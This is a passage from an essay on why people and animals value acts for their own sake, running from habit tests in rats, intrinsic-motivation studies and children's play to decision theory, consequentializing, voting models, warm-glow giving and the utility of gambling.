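Adams withheld the pellets in the third stage because a rat that received one might learn during the test that pressing now led to something it disliked. Without pellets, it had to rely on what it had already learned. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less if they had an aversion to pellets, but among rats that had earned 500, the aversion made no clear difference. Psychologists usually conclude that the first group pressed to get pellets and the second pressed from habit.

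The amount of training doesn't always have this simple effect. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, researchers trained rats for 2, 8, 16 or 31 sessions, and only the rats with 16 sessions pressed less once the reward had lost its value. The rats with 31 sessions clearly preferred their own lever to an unfamiliar one and pressed it in bursts. The rats with 2 or 8 sessions did neither, so they apparently kept pressing because they were still learning the task, not out of habit.

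A 2026 study, *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, used a gentler method. Before one test, each mouse had 45 minutes to fill up on the flavour of liquid food it had earned by pressing. Before another, it filled up on a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned.

### Could the test be used on a stroll?

To use Adams's test on the woman who strolls after supper, we would have to spoil the outcome of her strolling without changing the strolling, and then let her stroll with the outcome missing. But she isn't strolling to get anything separate from the stroll. We also couldn't break the link between act and outcome, since nobody can give her a stroll whether or not she strolls. Since we can't carry out the test, it doesn't classify her stroll as a habit.

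An observer might go wrong by assuming he knows which outcome she walks for. Suppose he notices that she often buys a bun on the way. If he puts her off buns and she still walks as far, he has shown only that she wasn't walking for the buns, not that she walks out of habit. *Hierarchical Action Control* likewise warns that it isn't straightforward to show that an action is a habit.

A better version of the test would have a friend take her on a ten-mile walk in the afternoon, so that she has had her fill of walking, as the mouse had of its flavour. If she then stays in, her decision depends on what a stroll is now worth to her. We would have to look at whether she sets out, because sore feet might cut the walk short even if she had gone out from habit.

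Adams's experiment tests, as he intended, whether a rat's lever pressing depends on what the food is worth to it. But behavior can be something other than "goal-directed" in this sense or "habitual".

### Monkeys with nothing to gain

Some animals work at tasks even when they are offered no reward. In 1950 Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer gave rhesus monkeys mechanical puzzles with parts such as pins, hooks and hasps. The monkeys got no food for undoing the parts, but they kept working on the puzzles and became good at them. When the experimenters later added food, the monkeys performed worse.

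*Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) recounts that the leading psychological theories of the time, which explained behaviour by external rewards or by drives such as hunger, had difficulty explaining play and exploration. The Harlows and Meyer proposed a further "manipulation drive". This is close to saying that the monkeys undid latches because they wanted to, though their improvement is some evidence beyond the fact that they did it. They may also have undone the latches because they had little else to do in a cage.

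Psychologists now call behaviour done for its own sake intrinsically motivated. Early studies showed that an animal can explore for the sake of exploring. In *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, Fishbach and Woolley complain that their colleagues drew too much from these studies and assumed that intrinsic motivation is always curiosity. It can also occur without curiosity, as when two close friends enjoy an evening together without learning anything new.

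### Gold stars for drawing

In 1971, Edward Deci tested how payment affects people's willingness to do something for its own sake, using students who were solving a block puzzle. He left them alone for eight minutes in each of three sessions and timed how long they kept working on it. Twelve students received a dollar per solution in the second session only. Their average free time on the puzzle fell from 248 seconds in the first session to 199 in the third, while the average for twelve unpaid students rose from 214 to 242. The difference hints that payment made students less willing to do the puzzle for its own sake, but it fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

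Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) did the best-known study of this kind at a nursery school. They chose 51 children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens and asked each child to draw for a few minutes. They promised some of the children a "Good Player Award", a certificate with a gold star and a red ribbon. A week or two later, the pens were back in the classroom with no award offered, and observers recorded how much of their free time the children spent drawing.

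| Group | Share of free time spent drawing |
|---|---|
| Promised an award and given it | 8.6% |
| Given the same award as a surprise | 18.1% |
| No award | 16.7% |

The surprise award did no harm, so the certificate itself did not put the children off. Lepper and his colleagues thought that a child who had drawn *for* an award came to see drawing as something she did for awards. They called this overjustification. Deci and Richard Ryan, who developed self-determination theory, put more weight on autonomy. On their view, a promised reward can make people feel that somebody else is controlling what they do.

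Later reviewers disagreed about how common the effect is. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined 96 experiments and concluded that rewards do little harm overall. Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan replied in 1999 with 128 experiments. They found that people rewarded just for taking part later spent less time on the activity than unrewarded people, by an average of 0.40 standard deviations. The difference was 0.36 when people had to finish the task to get the reward, and 0.28 when they had to do it well. People who were praised later spent more time on the activity, by 0.33 standard deviations.

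Deci and his colleagues objected, in part, that Cameron and Pierce had mixed boring tasks with interesting ones, even though rewards can't reduce an interest that people never had. When Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko separated the two in 2001, they found that rewards could increase the time people spent on boring tasks. For interesting tasks, they too found harm from tangible rewards that people expected and that depended only loosely on how well they did. Both sides therefore accept the effect under conditions much like those at the nursery school. In *The role of rewards in motivation*, Bardach and Murayama try to move past the question of whether rewards are good or bad for motivation, using a framework in which gaining knowledge can itself be rewarding.

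The dispute has little bearing on why the children drew. Fishbach and Woolley write that the children drew to express themselves, but the observers recorded only how long they drew. A child may draw to please her teacher, or to have a picture to take home to her grandmother. The free-time measure can also fail to separate different ends. In one version that Fishbach and Woolley used, people could stay behind to finish a story or find the last difference between two pictures. Someone who stays may want to have finished, which is a telic end, more than she wants to keep reading or looking.

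### When the activity merges with its goal

Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018) try to fit activities like drawing into a goal model in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*. On their theory of means-ends fusion, every activity serves a goal, but a person may see the activity and the goal as more or less separate. The more she sees them as one, the more intrinsically motivated she is. Fishbach and Woolley give a stroll in the park as an example of very strong fusion. If she walks through the same park to work, watching the time and trying not to arrive sweaty, she sees walking as a means.

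The theory predicts that four things will make an activity and its goal merge:

- **Repetition.** Someone who often feels that she is expressing herself when she writes will come to want to write.
- **Uniqueness.** An activity will lose some of its appeal if people give it extra purposes. Nursery children ate less of a food after hearing that it would help them to read or count.
- **Similarity.** It is easier to merge learning with the goal of improving than with the goal of relaxing.
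- **Immediacy.** A reward that comes at once will merge with the activity more than the same reward later.

Uniqueness suggests a different reading of the gold stars, in which the promised award gave drawing a second goal and so weakened its link with the first. But immediacy predicts that a bonus paid promptly can make people *more* interested in the task itself, which seems at odds with the nursery study. Studies reported in *It's about time* found this effect, and Liu, Yang and colleagues (2022) repeated the test in China in *Do Immediate External Rewards Really Enhance Intrinsic Motivation?* They asked 87 students to read extracts from the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius for a basic payment. A third expected an extra 5 yuan straight afterwards, a third expected it three days later, and a third expected no bonus. On a scale from 1 to 7, average interest in the reading was 5.15 with the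 prompt bonus, 4.41 with the delayed bonus and 3.77 with no bonus. The difference between a prompt and a delayed bonus was statistically significant, but the difference between a delayed bonus and none was not.

Liu and colleagues worried that students might have mistaken their pleasure about the money for interest in the book. In a second experiment, students came back after three days to read another extract. By then, one group had already received its bonus and the other was about to receive it. If anticipating money created false interest, the group still waiting should have reported more interest. Instead, its interest score was 4.41, compared with 5.18 for the group that had already received the bonus.

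This helps to answer the worry, but it is hard to explain with the fusion theory. At the second reading, the students who were still waiting were the ones with an immediate reward, so if only immediacy mattered, they should have been more interested. A defender of the theory has to say that the first group had already come to associate reading with reward, and that the association lasted. That is possible, but each group had only 29 students, and the result only just reached significance.

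Repetition also makes it hard to tell whether an act is valued for its own sake or done out of habit. According to the fusion theory, repeatedly pairing an act with a reward can make someone value the act as an end in itself. According to the usual reading of Adams's experiment, the same repetition can make the act a habit. In both cases we would expect the act to continue when the reward is no longer worth having. Fishbach and Woolley mention a pigeon that gets excited while it pecks for food and seems to value pecking itself, but the excitement may be about the food.

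The theory also counts some strange things as done for their own sake. Fishbach and Woolley say that an addict can no longer separate taking opioids from feeling well. But he might gladly stop if he could feel just as well without the drug. Nobody offered the students in Guangzhou the bonus without the reading, so they too might have been happy to skip the reading. A strong association between an activity and a goal makes the activity attractive, but a person may still want it only for what it brings.

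*A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow* (2022) makes the link between means and end more exact. Flow is the experience of being absorbed in what one is doing. The theory ties it to mutual information, which measures how much knowing the means *M* tells us about whether the end *E* comes about:

I(*M*; *E*) = Σ p(*m*, *e*) log₂ [p(*m*, *e*) / (p(*m*) p(*e*))]

Suppose a player hits half the tiles in a computer game. If she wins a bonus 90% of the time after a hit and 10% of the time after a miss, the mutual information between hitting and winning is about 0.53 bits. If the chances are 60% and 40%, it falls to about 0.03 bits, and she should find the game less absorbing. Fishbach and Woolley report that people found a tile game more engrossing when clicking was more closely tied to winning.

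The formula suits a game better than a stroll. When the means and the end are the same, their mutual information equals the uncertainty about whether the activity will happen. The woman on the path is sure that she is strolling, so the mutual information is zero, even though the theory of fusion treats a stroll as an almost perfect case.

Even so, the fusion theory is more informative than the remark that she strolls because she wants to. It predicts what would strengthen or weaken her desire to stroll, and some of its predictions could turn out to be false.

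### Taking the long way round

In most of these studies, adults set the task. In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) looked at what children do when they can make a task harder for themselves. They put a box of stickers in the middle of a rug, at the end of a spiral path of coloured dots. In another room, they put some pencils in a cup within easy reach and stuck others high on a wall. The experimenter either asked a child to help by fetching the stickers or a pencil, or suggested playing a game to get them.

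In a second task, the child had to find a ball that might be in a single drawer or in one of twelve, or a musical button that might be on a toy with two buttons or on one with eight. The sensible plan is to try the smaller set first. This time the children who weren't playing wanted the ball or the music for a toy, so they weren't just being efficient for somebody else. The table gives the number of four- and five-year-olds who chose the option that took more work.

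| Task | For a practical purpose | In play |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching a pencil or stickers (38 children) | 7 | 25 |
| Searching (40 children) | 9 | 24 |
| Searching, repeated with 40 other children | 10 | 30 |

With the stickers, 12 of 19 children took a needlessly hard route when playing, and none of 19 did when helping. The result for the pencils was weaker, since 7 of 19 children reached for the wall even when helping.

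The children weren't acting at random. All 13 who wanted a pencil from the wall reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who took a roundabout route to the stickers kept to the spiral. One child went round five times and once put the stickers back so she could go round again. Most children also judged the difficulty of the search correctly. In the repeated study, 21 of the 30 children who chose to play with the larger set said that the smaller one would be easier if they "really wanted" to find the thing.

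If the stickers have a utility of 10 for a child, and taking the straight route subtracts 1 while taking the spiral subtracts 4, the straight route is worth 9 and the spiral 6. Since the stickers are the same either way, a child who takes the spiral must care about something else. Chu and Schulz say that children at play change their own utility function and then act efficiently by the new one. They call such play conditionally rational. This resembles the philosophers' account of games, in which players take up a goal for the sake of the struggle, except that these children made up their own rules as they went along.

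The children may have been showing only that they knew what a game is, because the experimenter used the words "play" and "game". In the search task, a child who wants a good game of hide-and-seek also has an ordinary reason to prefer twelve drawers to one, because with one drawer the game ends at once. This explains the choice by the child's enjoyment of searching, but it doesn't make searching a means to get the ball. Three-year-olds also chose the larger set most of the time in both conditions, so the contrast between the conditions may depend on understanding which search is easier.

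Researchers often explain exploratory play by what children learn from it. Chu and Schulz doubt that learning is a sufficient explanation here, because a child who can already walk learns little from following a spiral. They suggest that inventing needless problems may help people think of new ideas in the long run. That would explain why humans play, even if the child with the stickers isn't trying to become more inventive.

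### Is enjoyment the hidden end?

A defender of goal-directed models can say that all these agents were seeking enjoyment. On this account, the monkeys enjoyed the latches, the promised award made drawing less enjoyable, and the spiral was more enjoyable than the straight line. The data fit this explanation well, partly because psychologists often measure intrinsic motivation by asking people how much they enjoy something. Of the seven questions Liu and colleagues asked, six were about interest and enjoyment. Such a scale can't show whether someone values an activity for another reason.

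But enjoyment can keep a person going without being her goal. Fishbach and Woolley asked people about their New Year's resolutions and checked on them two months later. How much people enjoyed pursuing a resolution predicted whether they kept it, while its importance to them did not, even though they had made their resolutions because they were important to them. A man who joins a gym for his heart, and keeps going because he likes the rowing machine, may still be rowing for his heart. *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time Culture and Goal Domains* (2025) adds stronger evidence that enjoyment causes people to persist, because raising their intrinsic motivation helped them keep to their goals, but this doesn't show that enjoyment was their goal.

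Joseph Butler argued in the eighteenth century that many pleasures depend on wanting something other than pleasure. A child who gets round a spiral without stepping off is pleased only because she wanted to stay on it. In *Reconceptualizing Intrinsic Motivation*, Schwartz and Wrzesniewski (2019) make a related objection to the view that people do everything as a means to pleasure, and propose excellence as a goal. A violinist may spend an hour on a difficult passage, enjoy very little of it, and want to go on until she plays it well.

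An experimenter might not be able to settle the matter by devaluing enjoyment, as Adams devalued pellets. Suppose a harmless drug took away all the pleasure of drawing for an afternoon. A child who draws for pleasure should stop, but one who draws for the sake of drawing might stop too, since she may find it hard to see what is good about a picture she doesn't enjoy. If she kept drawing, a defender of the enjoyment theory could say she did so from habit.

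A more revealing test would be to offer her something else she would enjoy just as much, such as a puppet show. If pleasure is all she wants, she should be equally happy with either. If she insists on drawing, that is evidence that she wants to draw, but only if we can measure the two pleasures independently of her choice. Otherwise, someone who thinks she only wants pleasure can always say that she must have expected drawing to be more fun. Brain research might help with the measurement, and *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* expresses hope that it will help test theories of motivation. But even a reliable signal of pleasure would show only that she enjoys drawing, not whether she draws in order to enjoy herself.

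The enjoyment theory is least convincing for acts these experiments didn't study. The man who sits with his unconscious friend may be miserable the whole time. He might feel worse if he stayed away, but he could well be horrified if someone offered him a pill that would let him stay at home with an easy mind.

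## Can decision theory value an act as well as its results?

Utilities represent what a person prefers, whatever the reason, so a decision theorist doesn't have to claim that the man at his unconscious friend's bedside wants peace of mind or any other feeling. But standard decision theory assigns utilities to the consequences of acts, so it isn't obvious how to represent the value he sees in sitting with her.

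### Walking home or taking a taxi

The statistician Leonard Savage developed the standard version of decision theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* sets out its three ingredients. States describe matters outside the agent's control, such as the weather. Consequences are what may happen to her. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state, in effect a list of what would happen in each kind of weather. If a walk and a taxi ride had the same list, they would count as the same act.

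Savage proved that if someone's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, we can assign probabilities *P* to states and utilities *u* to consequences so that she always prefers the act *f* with the higher expected utility:

EU(*f*) = Σ P(*s*) × u(*f*(*s*))

For each state *s*, we multiply the utility of the consequence by the probability of the state, and then we add up the results.

Suppose a woman leaving the library can walk home or take a taxi, and thinks there is a 70% chance that it will stay dry. At first we count only the results. Getting home dry is worth 10 to her, getting home soaked is worth 4, and the taxi fare costs her 1.

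| | Stays dry (0.7) | Rains (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Walk, counting only arrival | 10 | 4 | 8.2 |
| Walk, counting the walk as well | 12 | 4 | 9.6 |

If she cares only about arriving, she should take the taxi. But if a dry walk is worth an extra 2 to her, she should walk. The extra 2 can't belong to the consequence "home dry", because she would also get home dry in the taxi. To count it, we have to split that consequence into "home dry, having walked" and "home dry, having taken a taxi".

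### Writing the act into the outcome

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished a *culmination outcome*, which is only how things end up, from a *comprehensive outcome*, which includes how they came about and who chose what. He imagined a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host put her in the most comfortable chair, but who won't rush to take it herself. She would end up in the chair either way, so the culmination outcome is the same, but the comprehensive outcome depends on whether the host gave her the chair or she grabbed it.

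Another economist, Peter Hammond, made this a general policy in 1988. He held that people should choose acts by their consequences, and that anything that ought to affect a choice counts as a consequence. The daughter can then prefer "I planted the tree, as I had promised" to "a neighbour planted it", and the man at the bedside can prefer "I sat with her" to "a volunteer sat with her".

This repair causes a technical problem because Savage's proof requires the woman to have preferences among far more acts than she could perform. Savage assumed that *every* function from states to consequences is an act, which decision theorists call the rectangular field assumption. The taxi example now has three consequences (she rode home, she walked home dry, she walked home wet) and two states, which makes nine functions. She can perform only two of them. One of the others has her riding home if it rains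 and having walked home if it stays dry. If she gets into a taxi before she knows the weather, this act requires her to have walked home on a dry evening even though she rode.

The assumption also implies that each consequence has a constant act, which produces it in every state. Gaifman and Liu, in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, call this assumption highly problematic. One constant act has the woman walking home dry through a downpour. Savage needed such acts because he ranked consequences by ranking the constant acts that produce them. This was fairly harmless when the consequence was only "home dry", since a taxi could get her home dry in any weather. But the more of the act we include in the consequence, the fewer acts could produce it.

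Savage was prepared to accept the strangeness. In a 1971 letter to Robert Aumann, he wrote that he would not mind being hanged as long as it did no harm to his health or reputation, and he thought it useful to talk this way. A harmless hanging would take a miracle, but one can perhaps imagine it. Having walked home by taxi is harder to imagine because it is a contradiction.

Later work has reduced the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* reports that adding other structure can give a result like Savage's without the rectangular field assumption, and that Gaifman and Liu get essentially his result with only two constant acts. So the difficulty comes from Savage's particular proof and doesn't show that a walk can't have a utility.

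### Acts as propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided the problem in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) by treating acts, states and consequences as the same kind of thing. All of them are propositions, such as "I walk home" or "it rains", and an act is a proposition that the agent can make true. Each proposition that she considers possible has a desirability, which measures how much she would welcome learning that it is true:

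Des(*A*) = Σ P(*S* | *A*) × Des(*A* & *S*)

Here the propositions *S* are mutually exclusive and cover every case, and P(*S* | *A*) is the probability of *S* given *A*. The desirability of walking is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 4 = 9.6, and that of taking the taxi is 9, as before. But the agent doesn't have to rank an act that turns a taxi ride into a walk. As *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* explains, Jeffrey's theory requires only that we can combine propositions with "and", "or" and "not", and the agent can leave out combinations she thinks impossible.

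Jeffrey's theory also puts acts and results on one scale. If the woman thinks she is equally likely to walk and to ride, "I get home" has a desirability of 0.5 × 9.6 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.3. She would therefore be a little more pleased to learn that she will walk home (9.6) than to learn only that she will get home.

One problem is that in Jeffrey's theory an act can gain value from being a sign of a good outcome that it doesn't cause. Suppose the woman's knee aches before rain, so she tends to walk on evenings that turn out dry. If she thinks that it stays dry on 90% of the evenings when she walks, the desirability of walking rises to 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 4 = 11.2, although walking does nothing to keep off the rain. Causal decision theorists reply that she should consider only what her act would bring about. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that she already knows whether her knee aches, so she learns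 nothing more about the weather from deciding to walk. Another problem is that a person's preferences usually don't determine a unique set of probabilities in Jeffrey's theory, whereas they do in Savage's.

Neither theory explains why the walk is worth 2 to her. She may love walking, want the exercise or have promised a friend that she would walk, and the sum would be the same in each case.

### A theory that forbids nothing?

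If we can write anything into an outcome, it is doubtful whether decision theory rules anything out. Critics make the same charge against the remark "she did it because she wanted to". Consider again the person whose choices between a stroll, a film and a talk are circular, so that no fixed numbers fit them. If we distinguish "a stroll when I could have seen a film" from "a stroll when I could have had a talk", and do the same for the film and the talk, there are six outcomes, and she has chosen between three separate pairs. We can then remove the inconsistency by giving 2 to whatever she picked in each pair and 1 to whatever she turned down, and this method would work for anyone's choices.

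John Broome replied to this charge in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the example of Maurice. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him, and he prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home. He explains that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome, so there are two different ways of staying at home.

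Broome argues that we may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If cowardice is a good reason for Maurice to think worse of an idle week at home, his preferences are consistent. If it isn't, both weeks at home are the same outcome and his preferences are circular. We can't test this by asking him to choose between "home, having turned down the mountains" and "home, having turned down Rome", since nobody can offer him both at the same time.

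Broome's rule allows the woman to treat walking home and riding home as different, because there is something pleasant about a walk on a dry evening. But she can't treat rides in taxis with even and odd number plates as different unless she can say why the difference matters. The rule is close to Anscombe's demand that the man who wants a saucer of mud say what is desirable about it.

This restores some content to the theory, but the content comes from outside it, because we have to decide what is worth caring about before we can tell whether anyone has been inconsistent. Someone who thinks, as some followers of David Hume do, that no preference is irrational in itself can't use Broome's rule. Broome accepted this and took it as an objection to their view. An economist who only wants to predict what shoppers do will be less willing to accept it, and may do better to settle on a list of outcomes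 before looking at the data.

### Rewriting moral theories

Moral philosophers have had a similar debate about consequentialism, the view that an act is right if and only if its outcome is best. Many people think the daughter ought to plant the tree because she promised, even if nothing better comes of it. A consequentialist can answer that the broken promise itself makes the outcome worse. Some philosophers generalize this reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to "consequentialize" a rival theory is to construct a ranking of outcomes that yields the same, or nearly the same, verdicts about which acts are right. Portmore (2007) argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* that one can do this for any plausible theory by taking whatever it considers relevant to an act and making that relevant to the ranking of outcomes.

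If this always worked, consequentialism would seem to mean only that right acts are right. Brown (2011) argues in *Consequentialize This* that it doesn't. He makes things as easy as possible for the consequentialist by letting an outcome be a whole possible world and defining "the good" as whatever we ought to maximise. The claim that we ought to maximise the good is still false if there is nothing we ought to maximise, even though it sounds like a tautology. Brown compares this to chemists' mistake in defining phlogiston as the substance that burning bodies release, when they release no such substance.

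He then proves that a theory can be rewritten in this way only if it meets three conditions:

- **Agent neutrality.** Given the same options, the same ones are right whoever is choosing.
- **No moral dilemmas.** In every situation, at least one option is right.
- **Dominance.** If *x* is right and *y* is wrong when both are available, then *y* is never right when *x* is available.

A theory on which each person must keep her own promises violates agent neutrality. Suppose that in one world the daughter keeps her promise and her brother breaks his, and that in another world the reverse happens. If they had to choose between these worlds, she ought to choose the first and he ought to choose the second, but no single ranking of the worlds supports both choices. One could give each of them a separate ranking, but Brown objects that there would then be no single thing, *the* good, that everybody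 ought to maximise. This matters for moral theory but much less for decision theory, where each person already has her own utilities.

A theory with absolute prohibitions can violate the ban on dilemmas. If breaking a promise is always wrong, someone who has promised to be in two places at noon has no permissible option.

To show how a theory can violate dominance, Brown considers the rule that an outcome is good enough if it contains at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. If the options contain 100, 80 and 120 units, the threshold is 96, so 100 is permissible and 80 is not. If the 120 is replaced with 60, the threshold falls to 80, and the option worth 80 becomes permissible although the option worth 100 is still there. No ranking that stays the same across situations can reproduce these verdicts. A woman who is content with any decent walk may well choose like this, so the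 limit also affects models of what people do.

Brown concludes that consequentialism has content because it is incompatible with some moral views. But his proof concerns only which acts are right, and he says that consequentialism, as he defines it, doesn't claim that acts are right *because* their outcomes are best. According to *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, the more important question is whether we should rewrite a theory in consequentialist terms even when we can. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) argues that even standard theories such as Aristotelian virtue ethics and Kantian ethics resist being rewritten this way.

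Aristotle's official shares out money fairly, but only to please powerful people. A ranking that puts fair shares first gives the right verdict on his act but leaves out his motive. If we included the motive in the outcome, the ranking would favour worlds in which people act justly without caring about rankings, and it would no longer describe what those people have in mind. Similarly, we can describe a person who honours a value as promoting a peculiar outcome, but she wouldn't explain herself that way.

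### A duty to vote

Economists and political scientists have often added a term for the value of the act itself to a model that failed without one. Such a term should be judged by whether it predicts anything we didn't already know when we added it.

In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs proposed a formula for the reward *R* of voting, which Sanders (1980), in *On the Costs, Utilities and Simple Joys of Voting*, gives as:

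*R* = *PB* − *C*

Here *B* is how much more the voter would gain from one party's victory than from the other's, *P* is the probability that her vote decides the election, and *C* is the cost of voting. *The Ethical Voter* repeats a remark by a character created by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, that a man is more likely to be killed on the way to the polls than to cast the deciding ballot. If *B* is $10,000 and *P* is one in ten million, *PB* is a tenth of a cent. Almost any cost of voting is greater than that, yet millions of people vote.

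William Riker and Peter Ordeshook (1968) therefore added a term *D* for citizen duty:

*R* = *PB* + *D* − *C*

A voter gets *D* from the act of voting, whoever wins, so the formula does not multiply it by the tiny probability that her vote decides the election. To test the formula, Riker and Ordeshook sorted people from surveys of three American elections into groups. They compared the turnout of groups that differed in only one term and counted how often the difference went in the predicted direction. Sanders repeated the test for 1972 with 1,734 people and included the cost of voting, which Riker and Ordeshook had left out. She estimated this cost from people's income, education, rural residence and recent moves.

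| | Comparisons as predicted, 1952–1960 | Comparisons as predicted, 1972 | Average difference in turnout, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring more who wins (*B*) | 18 of 18 | 34 of 36 | 11.8 points |
| Stronger sense of duty (*D*) | 28 of 30 | 15 of 18 | 12.4 points |
| Lower cost (*C*) | not tested | 30 of 36 | 9.4 points |
| Expecting a close race (*P*) | 15 of 18 | 11 of 18 | 1.7 points |

The duty term makes a testable prediction here, because the surveys measured duty separately from voting. In 1972 the measure was whether people agreed that someone who doesn't care how an election turns out shouldn't vote. Those who disagreed were more likely to say that they had voted. But Sanders relied on what people reported, and those who disagreed may also have been more ashamed to admit that they hadn't voted.

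The results for *B* and *P* are hard to reconcile with the rest of the formula. With a realistic *P*, caring a great deal about who wins adds almost nothing to *PB*, yet it was among the best predictors of turnout. Riker and Ordeshook supposed that people greatly overestimate their chance of deciding the election. But in that case, people who expect a close race should be much keener to vote, and they are hardly any keener. Perhaps someone who cares about a candidate wants to take part in supporting him, as a fan wants to be at the match. If so, part of the effect of *B* comes from how people value the act of voting, and defining *D* as a sense of duty to the system is too narrow.

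In *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (2006), Ordeshook, the surviving author, looks back at the accusation that *D* made voting rational by definition. He replies that nobody says this about hunger, and that we don't make rationality a tautology by explaining that a man entered a restaurant because his stomach was growling. This reply works if we have some sign of hunger other than his going in, such as his having missed lunch. A survey that asks about duty provides the same kind of separate evidence for *D*. If a modeller instead infers *D* from the fact that people voted, it adds no new information. In either case, *D* can't be used to predict which candidate they will vote for.

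### Giving that changes nothing

The economist James Andreoni added a similar term to models of charity. In his model, which Crumpler and Grossman, in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving*, set out, a donor's utility depends on three things:

*U* = u(*x*, *G*, *g*)

In Andreoni's model, a donor cares about *x*, the money she keeps to spend on herself; *G*, the total the charity receives from everyone; and *g*, her own gift. Andreoni called the satisfaction from *g* a "warm glow". A pure altruist's utility function has no separate term for *g*, because she cares how much the charity gets and not who gives it.

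The two kinds of donor should respond differently when a government taxes people and gives the money to charity. Suppose a pure altruist gives $100 and the government then takes $30 from her for the same charity. She will cut her gift to $70, which leaves both her and the charity with as much money as before. Andreoni showed that if donors get some private value from the act of giving, government grants will only partly replace private gifts. Crumpler and Grossman cite a review of field studies that found that a dollar of government spending reduced private donations by between half a cent and 35 cents. This fits the warm glow explanation, though it may also be that donors don't know what the government gives.

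Crumpler and Grossman therefore designed an experiment in which a gift could not increase the total the charity received. Each participant chose one of ten charities, and the experimenter promised that charity $10. The participant then received $10 and could give any part of it to the charity, but the experimenter's contribution would fall by the amount she gave. If she gave $2, the charity would get $2 from her and $8 from the experimenter, so a pure altruist should keep everything. (In the last of the six sessions, both amounts were $15.)

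Of the 102 participants who later showed they understood that their gifts would not help the charity, 56.9% gave something. The average gift, counting those who gave nothing, was 20.8% of the money they had received. In similar experiments where gifts did help the charity, people gave between 30% and 50%.

The experiment resembles the case of the neighbour who plants the pear tree, because it tests whether people still want to do something themselves when the result will come about anyway. But Crumpler and Grossman admit that there are other reasons for giving. Each dollar given saved the experimenter a dollar, so some participants may have given out of kindness to him. Others may have thought he wanted them to give. Some may also have been confused, and anyone who misunderstood the rules could err only by giving too much. In the first two sessions, 77% of those who understood the rules gave.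 In the later sessions, where participants took a short quiz about the rules just before deciding, 51% did.

Crumpler and Grossman also describe an experiment by Catherine Eckel and colleagues (2005), in which a charity started with $2 or $5 and the participant with the rest of $20. Some participants learned only these amounts. Others learned that they had started with $20 and paid a tax that went to the charity. When the charity started with $5 rather than $2, participants who knew about the tax reduced their own gifts by the full difference, while the others didn't reduce theirs. A pure altruist would have behaved the same way in both cases. Eckel and colleagues concluded that people got a warm glow from the tax as well. This counts against pure altruism, but it is odd evidence that people value *giving*, since the participants hadn't chosen to pay the tax.

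The warm glow term also implies that an extra dollar from others should replace less of a donor's own gift when others already give a lot. The charity then needs her money less, so more of her remaining reason to give should be the glow. *Why Do People Give?*, by Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, tested this at a low and a high level of giving by others and found that the extra dollar replaced less at the high level, as predicted. However, the warm glow was weak in the experiment, and altruism explained most of what people gave.

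So Andreoni's term yields predictions that a model without it doesn't, and experimenters can measure its size, but it is less clear what motive it represents. A donor may want a pleasant feeling, or she may think she ought to do her share regardless of how it feels. Andreoni calls a donor who cares only about *x* and *g* a "pure egoist", which assumes that she gives for the feeling. It would be odd to call the daughter an egoist for wanting to plant the tree herself.

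### The fun of a bet

People who enjoy betting are another problem for a theory that values acts by their results. In expected utility theory, the worth of a gamble is the average utility of its prizes, so the thrill of gambling is not counted. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the theory its modern form, wrote in 1944 that a specific utility of gambling "cannot be formulated free of contradiction on this level".

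Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker (2004), in *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*, explain why the obvious way of adding a value for the act of gambling fails. If the bonus or penalty for gambling can differ for every pair of a gamble and a sure thing, we can choose these values to fit any preferences at all, even circular ones, so the model predicts nothing.

They propose a stricter model with two utility functions. A sure amount *x* is worth v(*x*). A risky gamble that pays *x*₁ with probability *p*₁, *x*₂ with probability *p*₂ and so on is worth:

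*p*₁u(*x*₁) + *p*₂u(*x*₂) + …

The agent dislikes risk as such if u is lower than v, and enjoys it if u is higher. She follows ordinary expected utility theory when choosing between two risky gambles, and can depart from it only when one of the options is a sure thing.

This explains a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais devised. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Many of them also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. These two preferences together violate expected utility theory, because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million added to both. Diecidue and colleagues give an example in which u is always 95% of v. The 10% chance of $5 million is then worth 0.59 and the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.48, so the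 agent prefers the riskier gamble. In the second choice, the gamble is worth 4.49 and the certain million is worth 4.62, so the agent prefers the certain million, to which the 5% reduction doesn't apply.

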